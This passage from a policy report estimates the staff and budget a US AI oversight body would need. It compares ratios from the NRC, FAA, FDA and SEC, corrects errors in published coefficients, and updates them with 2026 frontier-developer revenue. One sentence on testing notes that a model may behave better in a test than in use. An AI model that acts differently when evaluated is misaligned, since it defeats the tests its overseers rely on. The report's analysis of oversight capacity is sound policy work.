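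They roughly calculate whether more supervisors would be worthwhile, though their model doesn't identify the right number. Increasing the budgets of the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC by 1% would have cost $47 million in 2017. They estimate that 1% more supervisory hours would reduce the chance of a bank failing by 0.012 percentage points. If bankruptcy costs 12% of a bank's assets, that reduction would save about $270 million a year across $19 trillion of bank assets.

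The weak point of this calculation is that it applies one average effect to all $19 trillion in assets. Large banks hold most of those assets, but only one of the banks that ranked among the largest in their districts failed during the period. The estimated effect on failures therefore comes almost entirely from smaller banks and may not hold for the largest ones. Even if the benefit were only a fifth as large, it would still slightly exceed the cost.

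## How many AI overseers would the older ratios imply?

The four agencies spend between $241,000 and $457,000 a year per employee, but their staff per billion dollars of industry revenue varies more than tenfold. For the FAA and FDA, the table counts only the parts that resemble AI oversight, which are the FAA's safety arm and the FDA's prescription drug review.

| | NRC | FAA safety arm | FDA drug review | SEC |
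|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,802 (fiscal 2026) | 7,477 (January 2026) | 5,153 (fiscal 2025) | 4,177 (2027 request) |
| Budget | $971.5 million (fiscal 2026) | $1.80 billion (fiscal 2026) | $1.76 billion (fiscal 2025) | $1.91 billion (2027 request) |
| Cost per FTE | $347,000 | $241,000 | $341,000 | $457,000 |
| Industry revenue | $31.2 billion (2026 estimate) | $63 billion (2023 market report) | $487 billion (2024) | No comparable figure |
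| Staff per billion dollars of revenue | 90 | 119 | 10.6 | – |
| Budget as a share of revenue | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0.36% | – |
| Share of budget from fees | 84% | Almost none | 77% | Practically all |

The drug review figures come from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and the aviation headcount comes from the FAA's workforce plan. There is no revenue figure for the SEC because the $110 trillion of capital markets it oversees isn't income.

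The staff and revenue figures don't all come from the same year. In aviation, the staff figure is from 2026, but the revenue figure comes from a 2023 report. If revenue has grown by 20% since then, the ratio is 99 staff per billion dollars of revenue instead of 119.

### The estimate of hundreds of staff

Stein and colleagues applied similar ratios to AI in 2024, but counted only the public staff who collect evidence about companies or judge it, leaving out those who write rules and develop audit methods. They divided each count by the regulated industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the data company Statista's 2024 estimate for the American generative AI industry.

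Aviation has 1,822 staff for $63 billion, or 28.92 per billion dollars. At that ratio, $25 billion for AI gives 723 staff. The table shows the same calculation for all seven regimes in the summary.

| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue, billions | Staff per billion, as published | Multiplied by 25 | Published range for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 | 66.67 | 1,667 | 1,250–2,000 |
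| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 | 28.92 | 723 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 | 13.58 | 340 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 | 6.54 | 164 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | $9.7 | 0.24 | 6 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | $160.8 | 0.19 | 5 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 2 | $145 | About 0 | 0 | Under 30 |

The nuclear coefficient is about 350 times the one for credit ratings, so the implied number of AI overseers depends mainly on which regime AI resembles. Stein and colleagues ranked the regimes by how concentrated the market is and how critical the audits are. They call an audit critical if the product could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, companies' claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. Governments tend to do critical audits themselves, as in aviation, and leave less critical ones to private auditors, as in accounting.

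In this ranking, AI comes between aviation, which implies 723 staff, and power grid cybersecurity, which implies 340. Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction like the US would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains critical and concentrated. At $340,000 to $460,000 per person, 340 to 723 staff would cost $116 million to $333 million a year.

Their own scoring leaves AI's position much more open. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors and averaged the ratings. They were unsure how to rate AI on several factors, so its average could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end falls between credit ratings (1.5) and power grid cybersecurity (1.86), and the high end is above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). The scores are therefore consistent with any staff size from about five to more than 1,600.

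Stein and colleagues call the estimate rough and note that they studied what regulators do, not how well it works. The FAA office that oversees United Airlines had a third of its inspector posts vacant, so a government that copied the aviation ratio would also copy some of that shortage.

### Errors in the nuclear figure

The nuclear coefficient doesn't match its inputs. The appendix lists 36 staff and $0.36 billion of revenue, which gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.67. A coefficient of 66.67 would require either 24 staff or $0.54 billion of revenue. With a coefficient of 100, the estimate for AI rises from 1,667 to 2,500 staff, well above the published range.

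Only 12 of the 36 people are counted as cybersecurity staff. Stein and colleagues divided 108 NRC staff equally among the duties in a budget document and kept three groups of 12. One group supports the cybersecurity program, another handles fitness for duty, which includes drug and alcohol testing of plant workers, and the third runs inspections in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. Counting only the cybersecurity group would give 33 staff per billion dollars and 833 overseers for AI.

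A more serious problem is that the $0.36 billion covers only cybersecurity sales to American nuclear plants. Stein and colleagues estimated the figure from the worldwide cybersecurity market for the energy sector, assuming sales divide equally among several types of customer.

The calculation multiplies the ratio of cybersecurity inspectors to cybersecurity sales by AI companies' total revenue. The ratio is defensible because both figures cover the same activity, but the AI equivalent of cybersecurity sales would be what AI companies spend on security. If they spent 2% of $25 billion in revenue on security, the corrected coefficient would imply 50 staff, not 2,500.

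Dividing the 36 NRC staff by the plants' $31.2 billion in electricity sales also avoids the mismatch. It gives 1.2 staff per billion dollars, which implies 29 staff for AI. The nuclear and power grid estimates that divide by cybersecurity sales both have this flaw, so neither is a sound basis for an AI budget.

### The choice of aviation staff

The aviation calculation is more useful because it divides staff by sales of the products the FAA certifies. But 1,370 of the 1,822 staff come from Flight Standards, the part of the FAA that oversees airlines, repair shops, pilots and private flying, while the $63 billion in sales covers only commercial aircraft.

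| FAA staff counted | Number | Staff per billion dollars | AI staff at $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification staff in Stein and colleagues' count | 452 | 7.2 | 179 |
| Stein and colleagues' full count | 1,822 | 28.9 | 723 |
| All inspectors and engineers, fiscal 2025 | 4,814 | 76 | 1,910 |
| Whole safety arm, January 2026 | 7,477 | 119 | 2,967 |

The 452 certification staff are the best match for the revenue, because they oversee the design and production of aircraft. But an agency also needs people to write rules, train inspectors, run computer systems and manage staff. The 1,822 auditors are therefore too few for a whole agency, even if the FAA is the right model. The full safety arm includes these support staff, but also people who oversee private pilots and flight schools.

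### The low estimates

The finance row covers only the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which oversees the firms that grade how safe bonds are. Stein and colleagues counted 30 of the office's 47 staff, assuming that an examination takes as much staff time as processing a filing. They divided the 30 by $160.8 billion in revenue, which is so large that it probably includes much more of the finance industry than credit ratings. If the right revenue were a tenth of that, the coefficient would be 1.9 instead of 0.19.

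The accounting row leaves out everyone at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Adding the board's 900 or so staff raises the ratio from almost zero to 6.2 per billion dollars, and the AI estimate from zero to 155 people.

The radio device row has an arithmetic problem. Stein and colleagues put American revenue at 29% of a worldwide $33.5 billion, or $9.7 billion. Eight staff divided by that revenue is 0.82 staff per billion dollars. Dividing by worldwide revenue instead gives their figure of 0.24. The correction raises the AI estimate from 6 to 21, still within their range of under 30.

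After these changes, four ratios are fairly close together: 6.2 for accounting, 6.5 for medical devices, 7.2 for aircraft certification and 10.6 for drug review. With AI revenue of $25 billion, they imply 155 to 265 staff. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because the drug figure includes support staff and the medical device figure leaves many of them out. Still, these ratios are better guides than the cybersecurity figures because they divide staff by the sales or fees of the businesses whose work those staff check.

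### AI revenue in late 2026

Revenue has grown a lot since the 2024 estimate, especially at the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a stock market filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

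OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the revenue figure to an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors.

Together the two companies earned $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. A year earlier, the annual pace was about $21 billion, so the ratios would imply roughly five times as many AI overseers in 2026 as in 2025.

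The $108 billion covers worldwide sales, so it isn't directly comparable with the $25 billion in the 2024 estimate, which was for the American market. If only half the sales were American, the staffing estimates based on $108 billion would fall by half. On the other hand, the $108 billion leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX, which also develop advanced models but earn most of their money from other businesses.

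The two companies also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales. If $2 billion of Anthropic's quarterly revenue went to partners, leaving it out would cut the annual total by $8 billion and the aviation-based estimate by 231 people, with no change in either company's models.

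For companies growing this fast, the estimate depends on how "annual revenue" is defined. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Adding the third quarter's $17 billion gives $33.3 billion for the first nine months, while multiplying that quarter by four gives $68 billion. The aviation coefficient implies 963 overseers on the nine-month figure and 1,967 on the annualized one.

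### The updated estimate in staff and dollars

The table applies both sets of ratios to $108 billion of revenue. The costs are based on $340,000 to $460,000 per FTE, which is about what the NRC, the FDA's drug program and the SEC spend.

| Ratio | Staff per billion dollars | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $108 billion | Annual cost at $108 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings, as published | 0.19 | 5 | 21 | $7–10 million |
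| Medical devices | 6.54 | 164 | 706 | $240–325 million |
| FDA drug review | 10.6 | 265 | 1,143 | $389–526 million |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 13.58 | 340 | 1,467 | $499–675 million |
| Aviation, Stein and colleagues' count | 28.92 | 723 | 3,123 | $1.1–1.4 billion |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, as published | 66.67 | 1,667 | 7,200 | $2.4–3.3 billion |
| Whole NRC | 90 | 2,245 | 9,699 | $3.3–4.5 billion |
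| Whole FAA safety arm | 119 | 2,967 | 12,818 | $4.4–5.9 billion |

The cost range leaves out the FAA's $241,000 per employee, which is probably too low for AI specialists. Stein and colleagues found typical salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for engineers who build deep learning software, compared with $113,000 to $128,000 for aircraft engineers. At the FAA's rate, the 12,818 staff would cost $3.1 billion a year. All these cost estimates are based on older agencies' expenses, so they don't include the computing power that an AI regulator would need to test models.

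Updating only the revenue figure raises the number of overseers implied by the aviation ratio from hundreds to 3,123. Stein and colleagues classed 86% of the aviation staff as technical, so about 2,700 of those overseers would need technical skills. The FAA managed to hire only 398 inspectors and engineers in fiscal 2025.

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the two companies' combined revenue rose from an annual rate of about $73 billion to $108 billion. At the aviation ratio, that increase would have meant about 1,000 more overseers. Price changes would also affect the number. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. At an annual rate, that is $2.4 billion, which would mean 69 fewer overseers for the same service.

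The SEC's ratio measures staff against the value of securities, so it has to be multiplied by the AI companies' valuations. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was seeking $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing, according to The Straits Times. At the SEC's 38 staff and $17.3 million per trillion dollars, the two companies would need about 100 overseers and $46 million a year. The calculation is loose, because the SEC protects investors and doesn't test whether companies' products are safe.

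### Counting developers instead of revenue

The number of companies an agency has to visit depends little on revenue. The US has about five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Stein and colleagues assumed six firms when they scored the AI market's concentration, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. A broader definition could include smaller American companies and foreign developers that sell in the US.

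| Older ratio | Staff per unit | Staff for five developers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff per registered investment adviser | 0.26 | 1.3 | $0.4–0.6 million |
| NRC staff per reactor | 29.5 | 148 | $50–68 million |
| NRC staff per plant site | 51 | 255 | $87–117 million |
| FAA inspectors for large aircraft manufacturing | 57 | 285 | $97–131 million |

The SEC ratio is useless here because most investment advisers are tiny compared with OpenAI. The aircraft comparison is closer, since Boeing is also a large company with complex products. But the FAA's engineers and Boeing's delegated unit also do some of the checking.

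A reactor is quite different from an AI developer because it has a fixed design and performs the same task for decades, while a developer may work on several new models at once. The nuclear ratios also include the NRC's oversight of hospitals and fuel plants, which makes them too high for reactors alone.

Even so, counting firms is a useful test of the revenue estimates. The aviation ratio implies 3,123 staff for the two companies that earn the $108 billion, or about 1,560 each. That is 27 times the number of inspectors the FAA assigns to large aircraft manufacturing. A developer's sales alone don't justify watching it that closely, though an AI regulator might have other reasons to do so.

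The totals also depend on the number of developers, which is uncertain. Ten developers instead of five would double every total in the table, although the developers' combined revenue might barely change if the extra firms were small.

### Counting model releases

If a regulator checks each new model before release, the number of releases may be a better measure of its workload. Suppose the five developers each release four major models a year, or 20 in total. In the survey that Stein and colleagues used for a separate bottom-up estimate, an important update, such as the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, counted as a new model.

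For each new drug application, the FDA's drug program has about 33 staff and spends $11.2 million. At the same ratios, overseeing 20 AI model releases a year would take 656 staff and $224 million a year, and overseeing 50 would take 1,641 staff and $560 million.

These averages include staff who do the program's other work. The program had 3,891 submissions of all kinds in fiscal 2025, most of them requests to change how a drug is made. That works out to only 1.3 staff per submission, or 26 people for 20 model releases. A minor model update might take as little work as a small manufacturing change, but a new frontier model would take more.

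The NRC's new caps on licensing fees give another estimate, based on hours of review. At $337 an hour, the $30.1 million cap for a licence to build and operate a reactor pays for about 89,000 hours. At 1,481 billable hours a year, that is about 60 years of one reviewer's work.

| NRC review at the fee cap | Reviewer-years each | Reviewers for 20 a year | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a reactor's licence | 11 | 216 | $108 million |
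| Combined licence for an advanced reactor | 29 | 585 | $292 million |
| Combined licence with no earlier approvals | 60 | 1,206 | $602 million |

The hourly rate includes support staff and agency-wide costs, so the total workforce would be larger than the number of reviewers. But the caps are the most a company pays in review fees, and many reviews should take fewer hours than the caps would cover.

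Reactor and drug reviews both assess a product before customers can use it, so they resemble model testing more closely than a count of firms does. But neither has to keep pace with several releases a year from the same company. A review that occupies 60 people for a year could be done by 240 in three months, but only if the regulator can find enough suitable people and give them other work afterwards.

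### What moves the answer

The older ratios imply anywhere from one overseer for the whole industry (the SEC's ratio of staff to investment advisers) to 12,818 (the FAA's ratio of safety staff to revenue). Neither extreme is credible. The more reasonable comparisons are the NRC's staff per reactor or site, the FAA's inspectors for large manufacturers, the drug and nuclear reviews of new products, and the ratios of about 6 to 11 staff per billion dollars. With 2026 revenue and 20 releases a year, these imply roughly 150 to 1,200 staff, costing about $50 million to $600 million a year.

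| Choice | Options compared | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Credit ratings or nuclear cybersecurity, as published | 350-fold |
| Revenue of the older industry | Electricity sales or cybersecurity sales for the same 36 NRC staff | 87-fold |
| What counts as a drug submission | All submissions or new applications only | 25-fold |
| Staff included | 452 certification staff or the whole FAA safety arm | 17-fold |
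| AI revenue | $25 billion or $108 billion | 4.3-fold |
| Number of developers | Five or ten | 2-fold |
| Cost per FTE | $340,000 or $460,000 | 1.4-fold |

Pay makes the least difference. Even if a government had decided exactly what to pay AI inspectors, it could still be unsure whether to hire 150 or 1,200.

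## Where do these comparisons mislead?

The estimate of 150 to 1,200 AI overseers assumes that the older agencies have enough staff and that their work resembles AI oversight. Both assumptions are doubtful. Some differences between the agencies' work and AI oversight make the estimate too low, some make it too high, and a few could do either.

### What Congress funded and what the job needed

If an older agency is short of staff, its ratio reflects that shortage. At the FAA's United Airlines office, filling the vacant posts would have increased the number of inspectors by 50%.

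Oversight of drugs after approval has had gaps too. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments for further studies. The companies were responsible for that work, so the delays weren't purely a staffing problem. But an AI regulator that copied the FDA's ratio might follow up just as poorly after release.

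A ratio can also overestimate what a new agency would need, since its overheads might be lower than the NRC's. But the evidence of shortages is stronger than the evidence of excess, so on balance this objection is a reason to raise the estimate.

It is best to compare regulators' results as well as their staffing. Research on Federal Reserve supervisors did this and estimated that more staff would have reduced bank distress during the financial crisis. Few other industries have similar studies. Without one, it is safer to treat the staffing ratio of an agency with documented shortages as a minimum.

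### Revenue, research, computing power or models

AI revenue has grown faster than any regulator could hire. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. A regulator that had 100 staff at the start of 2024 and kept pace with revenue would have needed about 1,500 by the end of 2025. Nothing suggests that the work of overseeing a handful of companies grew 15-fold in those two years.

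An estimate based on revenue can also be too low, because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. Anthropic had three unreleased models in August, September and November 2026, and the last was well ahead of the best model it was selling, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A drug that never reaches the market mostly goes unused, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use it.

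The boundary of the AI industry is unclear, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues. If every company that builds AI for its own use counts, Walmart is an AI company, as the report notes, and the industry's total revenue becomes enormous.

*Research spending* covers models that aren't on sale yet, but it gives much higher estimates. Suppose drug companies spend a fifth of their sales on research. The FDA's drug program would then have about 53 staff per billion dollars of research, compared with 10.6 per billion dollars of sales. An AI developer that had $10 billion in sales and spent $10 billion on research would need 106 overseers based on its sales, or 530 based on its research spending. Research spending also rises when researchers' pay or chip prices go up, even if companies train no more models.

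Computing power once looked like a better measure, because people assumed the most dangerous models would need the most of it. In 2023 the Biden administration set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, just above the number used to train the largest model then in use.

That assumption is weaker now. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in models' abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Public estimates had usually been too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also finds that better software lets developers reach the same ability with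 less computing power. If software halved the computing power needed for a given model, a ratio of overseers to computing power would halve the number of overseers, even though the model was just as dangerous.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter saw Kaplan's figures as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models could still leave out the strongest ones. Kaplan also thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Large data centres are hard to hide, so regulators can use computing power to find developers even if it is a poor guide to how many staff a regulator needs.

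*The number of models* tracks the work of testing most closely, but someone has to decide what counts as a new model. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to new software. Carpenter and Ezell note that either change can alter the model's risks.

| Measure | Estimate is too low when | Estimate is too high when |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | dangerous models aren't on sale yet | sales grow but the number of models doesn't |
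| Research spending | cheaper methods produce equally capable models | pay or chip prices rise |
| Computing power | better software replaces computing power | developers train inefficiently |
| Number of models | the count leaves out unreleased or modified models | minor updates count as new models |

Dividing by ability itself would avoid some of these problems, but nobody has a suitable unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has points that all represent the same amount of improvement. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It doesn't capture what the model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to do things like write code and solve science problems.

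Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A regulator could use these to help decide where to look, but could not calculate directly from them how many staff it needs.

A regulator would probably do best to estimate its testing work from the number of major models and its inspection work from the number of developers. Revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it is the least related to the regulator's workload.

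### Legal gates and settled tests

The NRC, FAA and FDA can refuse to let a product into use. Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's version *approval regulation*, in which a company must test its product first and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it can go ahead. The company therefore pays for the tests, and most of the cost comes from them rather than from the agency's decision.

A regulator without this power has to find out what companies are building, persuade them to share information and do more of the testing itself. The AI Now Institute calls the existing approval requirements for AI haphazard. For example, cloud services that hold federal data have to pass a security certification, but most AI products don't. Fines are a weak substitute, because the largest technology companies can treat them as a business expense.

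The US government has recently acted as if AI models needed its approval for release. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of a model at the White House's request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company can at least find out which evidence was missing.

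Voluntary access also has limits. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for information. A regulator with legal powers could demand the same evidence, but might still have to keep some of it secret.

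Drug reviewers also know much better than AI testers what to look for. Liver damage, for instance, is a common risk, and researchers have established ways to measure it and estimate how often it will happen. AI testers often can't list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

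*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An AI regulator therefore needs people to invent tests as well as run them, which raises the estimate.

A new AI regulator may also need more lawyers. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI Now Institute expects this to make a new agency's decisions easier to challenge.

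An AI body without the power to approve models doesn't need hundreds of people to process applications, so it has work for fewer staff now. But to be as sure of a model's safety as the FDA is of a drug's, it would need more staff than a body with that power.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that older regulators didn't start with these advantages. The 1906 food and drug law let the government inspect products and remove them from the market, but not block most new drugs. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and drug makers didn't have to prove that a drug works until 1962. Testing methods improved alongside the law. The FDA's present ratio may therefore be a better guide to a mature AI regulator than to one in its first few years. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if a regulator builds up slowly, the worst harms might come before it is ready.

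### One model with thousands of uses

A reactor generates electricity, and the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. But people use the same AI model to write software, summarise medical records and draft contracts, and the developer can't foresee every use. If one agency had to check all these uses, a cost ratio taken from nuclear or drug regulation would be far too low.

No single agency has to oversee every use of AI, because existing regulators already cover some of them. The FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission has explained how its powers over deceptive business practices apply to AI. Their work leaves less for a central AI agency to do, but it also means that agency's budget would understate the total cost of AI oversight. If ten regulators each hired 15 AI specialists, the government would have 150 more overseers who would not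 appear in the central agency's headcount.

The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach works best for a specific application of AI, such as a tool for reading X-rays, where testers can check whether it is safe and works. Testers may be unable to identify all the harms of the general model underneath in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulators' treatment of risks to the whole system may be a better guide for such models. This limitation weakens the earlier estimate based on the FDA's staff per drug application.

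The difference isn't absolute, because doctors can prescribe a drug for conditions it wasn't approved for, so the FDA doesn't control every use either. Governments could also have a central body test new models for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, while other regulators oversee AI in their own fields. The drug and reactor comparisons are more reasonable for a central body with this narrower job. The other regulators would need good information about the underlying models, which is why the AI Now Institute considers documentation from developers a minimum requirement.

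### The people whom the ratio leaves out

Government staff do only part of the checking in older industries. The FAA delegates some of its checks to designees, and drug companies run their own trials. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug even after the FDA approves it.

Regulated companies also have compliance departments, whose staff keep records, prepare reports and answer the regulator's questions. Carpenter and Ezell say these departments make a company more "observable". A bank regulator can follow hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter because people inside the bank compile them.

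Federal employment statistics count bank examiners by occupation, so the total includes people who work for banks as well as government supervisors. Carpenter and Ezell cite these statistics when they write that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Most of those 60,000 are unlikely to be federal supervisors, since the $4.7 billion that the three main federal agencies spent on supervision in 2017 would pay for only about 13,000 people at $350,000 each.

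If AI has fewer of these outside checkers, the public staff will have more to do, and an estimate based on an older industry's ratio will be too low. By 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both had some, who were responsible for documenting how the companies assessed catastrophic risks. Smaller developers, and companies that build products on someone else's model, may not have the staff or the access to do the same.

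Stein and colleagues suggest that private auditors could check developers' management and security, while public bodies concentrate on tests that involve serious dangers or sensitive information. They found that regulators in aviation, medicine and some other fields first learned how to do the checks themselves, then wrote clearer guidelines that allowed private auditors to take over more of the work. An AI regulator might therefore need more of its own staff in the early years than later. A government that wants to use an older regulator's ratio from the start also has to create the outside checks that regulator relies on.

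### A few large developers

A few companies earn most of the AI industry's revenue. That should reduce the number of staff a regulator needs, since it doesn't need a second team of experts when a developer doubles its sales. Similarly, a bank twice as large as another needs only about 52% more supervision for the same level of safety.

At the aviation ratio, the rise in AI revenue from $25 billion to $108 billion increases the estimate from 723 overseers to 3,123. If AI oversight had the same economies of scale as bank supervision, and the extra revenue came from the same companies, the estimate would rise only 2.4-fold, to about 1,750. This calculation is rough because it treats AI revenue like bank assets, and it doesn't test whether 723 was the right starting point.

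Overseeing even a very small industry would take a team large enough to cover every important danger. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't necessarily judge how well a company protects its computers. Stein and colleagues assume that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Testing for five threats at once would then take up to 60 people, whether the developer earned $1 billion or $50 billion.

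So a simple ratio is too low for a small industry and too high for one with a few very large firms. An agency could avoid both errors by starting with a minimum team and adding staff for each developer and major model. It might still watch the largest developers more closely than this method implies, as bank supervisors do with the largest banks.

### Equal headcount, unequal skill

Most federal employees can't earn close to what a leading AI company pays. The cap on ordinary civil service salaries was $197,200 in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic often advertised research engineer jobs at $300,000 to $500,000, and successful applicants could also receive shares. Stein and colleagues found much lower salaries for deep learning engineers, so their figures are a poor guide to the cost of hiring from frontier developers.

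A government with $40 million for salaries could pay about 200 people at the federal cap or 100 people at $400,000. The first option would give twice the staffing ratio, but it could be worse in practice if none of the 200 knew how to examine a frontier model. Aviation regulators have a similar problem, but the pay gap between FAA and Boeing engineers is much smaller than the gap in AI.

A shortage of technical experts is a stronger reason to expect a higher budget than a larger staff. Less experienced staff might take longer over each review, so a regulator might need more of them, but extra people can't always make up for missing expertise. Paying 500 technical staff an extra $200,000 each per year would add $100 million to a regulator's annual budget.

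Congress can make exceptions to federal pay limits. The SEC and the bank regulators have their own pay scales, which helps explain why the SEC costs more per employee than the other three agencies. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientific and technical staff as much as the president's salary of $400,000. But these exceptions help only if agencies use them, and the NRC has not used its pay flexibility. Some experts will accept lower pay because they think the work is important.

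### AI tools for both sides

AI could let each overseer do more, which would make the ratios from older industries too high for AI oversight. But AI also helps developers build models faster, which would make those ratios too low, and there is better evidence that it speeds up developers than that it helps overseers.

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI, though it had no decisive evidence. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. The industry as a whole may have accelerated less. When METR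 included models from all developers, its estimate for benchmark scores fell from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

A formula that METR (2026) published in July gives a rough idea of how much AI tools might help overseers. Anthropic's researchers produce about eight times as much code as before. If coding took up half their time before AI, the formula implies that their total output would rise to 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83, times its earlier level. This assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code and that the researchers can use it.

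Inspectors would probably gain less, because they also interview staff, visit sites and decide how serious a problem is. The table starts with 500 overseers and assumes their workload doubles while AI makes part of their work eight times faster. A "fixed mix" means every inspection still needs the same combination of tasks. A "flexible mix" uses METR's formula, which assumes overseers can get useful results by doing more of the faster tasks.

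| Part of the work that AI speeds up | Output per person | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| A fifth, fixed mix | 1.21 | 825 |
| A fifth, flexible mix | 1.52 | 660 |
| Half, fixed mix | 1.78 | 563 |
| Half, flexible mix | 2.83 | 354 |

In four of the five cases, the agency needs more than its original 500 people. It needs fewer only if AI speeds up half the job and inspectors can use all the extra output. The doubled workload is a guess, since faster progress doesn't necessarily mean twice as many models to test.

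People's own estimates of their gains are smaller than the eightfold increase in code. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

Overseers may also have weaker tools than the companies they examine. AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and use far more computing power than outsiders can, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment. A regulator could ask for access to those models, but it would then depend on the company's own product to investigate the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data.

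A small team can learn a lot if it has good access. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. It answered a fairly narrow question about one company, and a regulator would have many more to investigate. No one could have predicted from Anthropic's revenue how many people METR needed.

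### When a comparison is informative

An older regulator is a useful guide if it does a similar job with similar legal powers, and if there is some evidence that it has enough staff to do the job well. The head count also has to include everyone who does the checking, unless the AI industry has its own equivalent of the people left out. The measure of industry size has to rise and fall with the regulator's workload.

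NRC reviews of new reactors are the closest comparison to testing AI models before release. The agency records the hours its reviewers spend, so the comparison doesn't depend on electricity sales or the price of an AI subscription. The comparison is much less useful for an AI body that can't require a developer to submit a model, or that still has to invent most of its tests.

A comparison that fails one of these conditions can still give an upper or lower limit if it is clear whether the figure is too high or too low. The FAA's 57 inspectors for large aircraft manufacturers can rely on Boeing's delegated unit for much of the checking. If an AI developer has no such unit and the government wants equally thorough checks, 57 inspectors per developer is probably too few.

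## What do AI oversight bodies have now, and what would the tasks cost?

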